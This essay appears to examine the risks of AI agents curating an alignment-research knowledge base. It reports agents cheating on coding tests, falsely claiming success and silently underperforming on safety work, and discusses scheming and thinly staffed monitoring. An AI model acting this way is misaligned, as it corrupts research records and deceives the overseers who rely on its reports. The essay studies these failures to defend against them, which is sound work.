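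Alignment is also a young field with few experts, as Carlsmith notes. Many of its findings are therefore likely to rest on one or two papers, as M's does, with no replication to correct a bad summary.

The models that write, check and read an entry may also be related and share errors. For example, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa discloses that Claude checked the math but no second person did, so Anthropic's model checked an estimate of how useful Anthropic's models are. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. An entry that gave only the doubling would leave out both the limited checking and the disagreement.

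Shared assumptions can weaken a safety argument even if every paper in it is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose the initial chance that a model is scheming is 50%, and each of ten papers reports a test that a safe model passes 80% of the time and a scheming one 40%. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the odds that it is safe are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

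Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes as often as a safe one. Ten passes then multiply the odds that the model is safe by only about ten, which leaves a 9% chance of scheming. More papers based on the same theory would barely help, because the multiplier cannot exceed ten. A knowledge base that recorded each paper's data and authors but not its assumptions would not show the problem.

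Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors that remain in agents' work to be harder for people to spot, because training on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. The page on such a test might describe its questions and scores accurately, and a reviewer would have no reason to ask about the file name.

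More output also leaves less human attention for each piece. IT之家 reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent work a week for closer inspection, and that about 50 of these reach a person. Those 50 would probably not include a case where an agent left out a qualifier on a wiki page.

### A finding that needs its qualifiers

Much can depend on a few words, as two invented results show. Suppose a second team uses M to train an older model on factual questions alone, and finds that the model also stops lying in one simulated sales negotiation. Suppose also that a later review of many methods concludes that honesty training usually fails to carry over to new situations.

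An agent might shorten the first to "honesty training carries over" and the second to "honesty training does not carry over". These summaries contradict each other, but the sources don't, because one method can carry over even if most don't.

The false contradiction could then cause a second error. Theknowledge base would lose a promising result if it replaces old claims with newer ones, or the review's warning if it gives less weight to new claims that conflict with old ones. The records below would prevent both losses.

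| | Second paper on M | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training with M on factual questions also ended lies in a negotiation | Honesty training usually fails to carry over to new situations |
| Scope | One older model, one simulated negotiation | Many training methods |
| Kind of statement | Experimental result | General assessment of many results |
| What it leaves open | Whether the effect appears in other models and situations | Which methods are exceptions |
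| Link between them | A possible exception to the review's conclusion | A reason not to assume that the result extends to other situations |

The records should also show when both statements come from one company, so that nobody mistakes later agreement between its teams for outside confirmation.

The page itself can still be brief: "Training one older model with M on factual questions also ended its lies in one simulated negotiation, but honesty training usually fails to carry over to new situations." This sentence would stop a reader from treating the first result as a general solution.

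Finding no lies in 300 runs of the negotiation would not rule out a lie rate near 1% in similar negotiations, because a model that lies in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of telling no lies in all 300. The result would also set no limit on how often the model lies in different situations.

### Entries that are wrong for other reasons

All of these errors can occur even when an agent is doing its best. An agent may also cheat to get a better score, hold back effort or scheme. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A knowledge base entry that results from such behavior can look exactly like an honest mistake, but a better summary prompt won't prevent the behavior.

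Agents that hold back effort are a particular problem for negative results. Suppose an agent completes 30% of the steps in difficult coding tasks, but only 20% when the same tasks are part of a safety project, and does not disclose that its work is worse.

An open refusal would leave a visible gap in the knowledge base, which someone could fill. Silent underperformance could instead leave an entry such as "M does not work on the second model", which looks like a finding. Readers can't tell what caused a failure from that failure alone. In this example, the agent leaves 80 of every 100 steps undone in the safety project, but it would leave 70 of every 100 undone in other work too.

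An automatic monitor could easily miss work that is worse than the agent could have done. An operator can keep the agent's code and logs with each negative result and have a different model repeat the important experiments. If a model version is found to have deliberately underperformed, the operator can also use the provenance records to find the other negative results it reported.

Cheating could also spread between agents through a knowledge base, because agents can read each other's work there long after it was stored. If a stored experiment on M reached its score through a shortcut, agents that read it might learn the shortcut as well as the false result. The operator should therefore record which agents worked together, since five replications of M from one team could all depend on the same cheat.

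This risk complicates the advice to keep wrong claims on the page with a correction. A note that a result was invalid helps readers, but a detailed account of how the agent cheated might teach other agents to do the same. It would be safer to keep the note on the page and store the details where people can read them but working agents don't retrieve them.

### What agents may do better than people

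Human researchers also publish errors and build on them, as the citations about β amyloid showed, so a knowledge base curated by agents should be compared with the literature that people would otherwise read. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that errors in automated research will be harder to find. Agents can also read far more papers than any person, including the critical ones that other authors neglect.

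The Large Knowledge Model (LKM) found nearly twice as much known evidence as the standard search. Its first 20 results per claim contained 540 of the known cases, more than the standard search found in 50. Contradictions made up about 36% of what LKM found, close to their 39% share of all known cases, so the extra evidence didn't come mainly from one side.

However, the first relevant paper tended to appear further down LKM's list, so an agent that reads only the top few results could lose some of the benefit. Huang and colleagues also didn't test LKM specifically on alignment research.

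Replications may soon be more common. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Rerunning the experiment on M would reveal the error on a page that reports 14% as 4%. It wouldn't show that M works on other models, but an agent that can run the code can often substitute another model. Carlsmith points out that such experiments run at computer speed and often need much less computing power than capabilities research. A knowledge base could therefore require a new experiment before raising a claim's confidence label.

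When a proof checker accepts a theorem, nobody has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but people still have to check that the theorem means what the summary claims. For example, a proof that a model never "deceives" might define deception as giving a false answer to a question from a fixed list, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. The knowledge base should store the formal statement next to the summary so that readers can compare them.

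### Whether alignment research can be safely automated

Carlsmith argues that people should try hard to automate alignment research because, if AI greatly accelerates capabilities research while safety depends on a few human experts, those experts may run out of time.

Carlsmith proposes building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the alignment MVP first and use its help to build the superintelligence.

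To trust such a researcher, people need to be able to check its work or the process that produced it. Carlsmith illustrates the second approach with a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one, whereas the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove little. An entry's provenance record similarly lets a reader consider how the agent produced a claim as well as whether the claim looks right.

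How well people can check the work depends on its type. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

- **Improving a number**, such as a model's score on an honesty test. Anyone can see whether the score rose.
- **Normal science**, where researchers interpret experiments or check mathematics. This takes judgment, but people have a fairly good record at it.
- **Conceptual research**, where nobody can test the answer when it is needed and people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples, and disagreements there can last for generations.

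Much of alignment research is normal science, so Carlsmith expects that people can automate it with reasonable confidence. They could then use huge numbers of automated experiments to improve how they evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which forms of AI assistance help people find them. Carlsmith concludes that "we have a real shot" but that the plan could fail through poor evaluation, scheming, or too little time and effort.

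Bowkis and colleagues are more skeptical about the experimental stage. Even an ordinary experiment involves many judgments, such as which behaviors to look for and how to present the results, and someone then has to decide what the results imply for a more powerful system. They also see two problems with the main methods for supervising AI on hard questions, which break a question into easier parts. People may disagree about some of the parts, and no existing method reliably recombines the answers when their errors are correlated, as in the example of the ten papers.

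The other approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues object that confirming the skill had carried over would require evaluating the harder tasks, which is the original problem. Capabilities research may also be easier to automate because it has clearer measures of success, so extra effort on alignment might never close the gap between the two.

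Carlsmith partly answers these objections. The goal is research at the level of top human experts, which is easier to evaluate than superhuman work, and developers in other fields have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems. Slowing capabilities research would also give alignment research more time. These answers don't remove the problem of correlated evidence, and Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual because making one involves "stitching together diverse sources of empirical evidence".

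A research knowledge base does much of that combining. Both analyses therefore support treating its entries differently according to how easily someone can check them. If an agent records that M cut deceptive answers from 20% to 14% in one model on one test, another agent can rerun the experiment. No agent can check the claim that M would make a more powerful system honest in this way. The knowledge base should mark that claim as a judgment, list the assumptions behind it and let a person decide whether to rely on it.

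Bowkis and colleagues propose two studies that an operator could adapt. In one, an agent condenses a body of research into a few new outputs, and a separate agent tries to predict the original conclusions from these alone. For a wiki, the questions to the second agent should cover conditions, such as how many models the paper on M tested, as well as results. That agent should first answer without the summary, to show how much it already knew.

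In the other study, one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with the help of agents. An operator could remove qualifiers such as "in one model" from 50 pages in a copy of the wiki and count how many the usual review restores. If it restores 20, the review misses 60% of this kind of error. Using a copy keeps the false claims away from anyone who might act on them.
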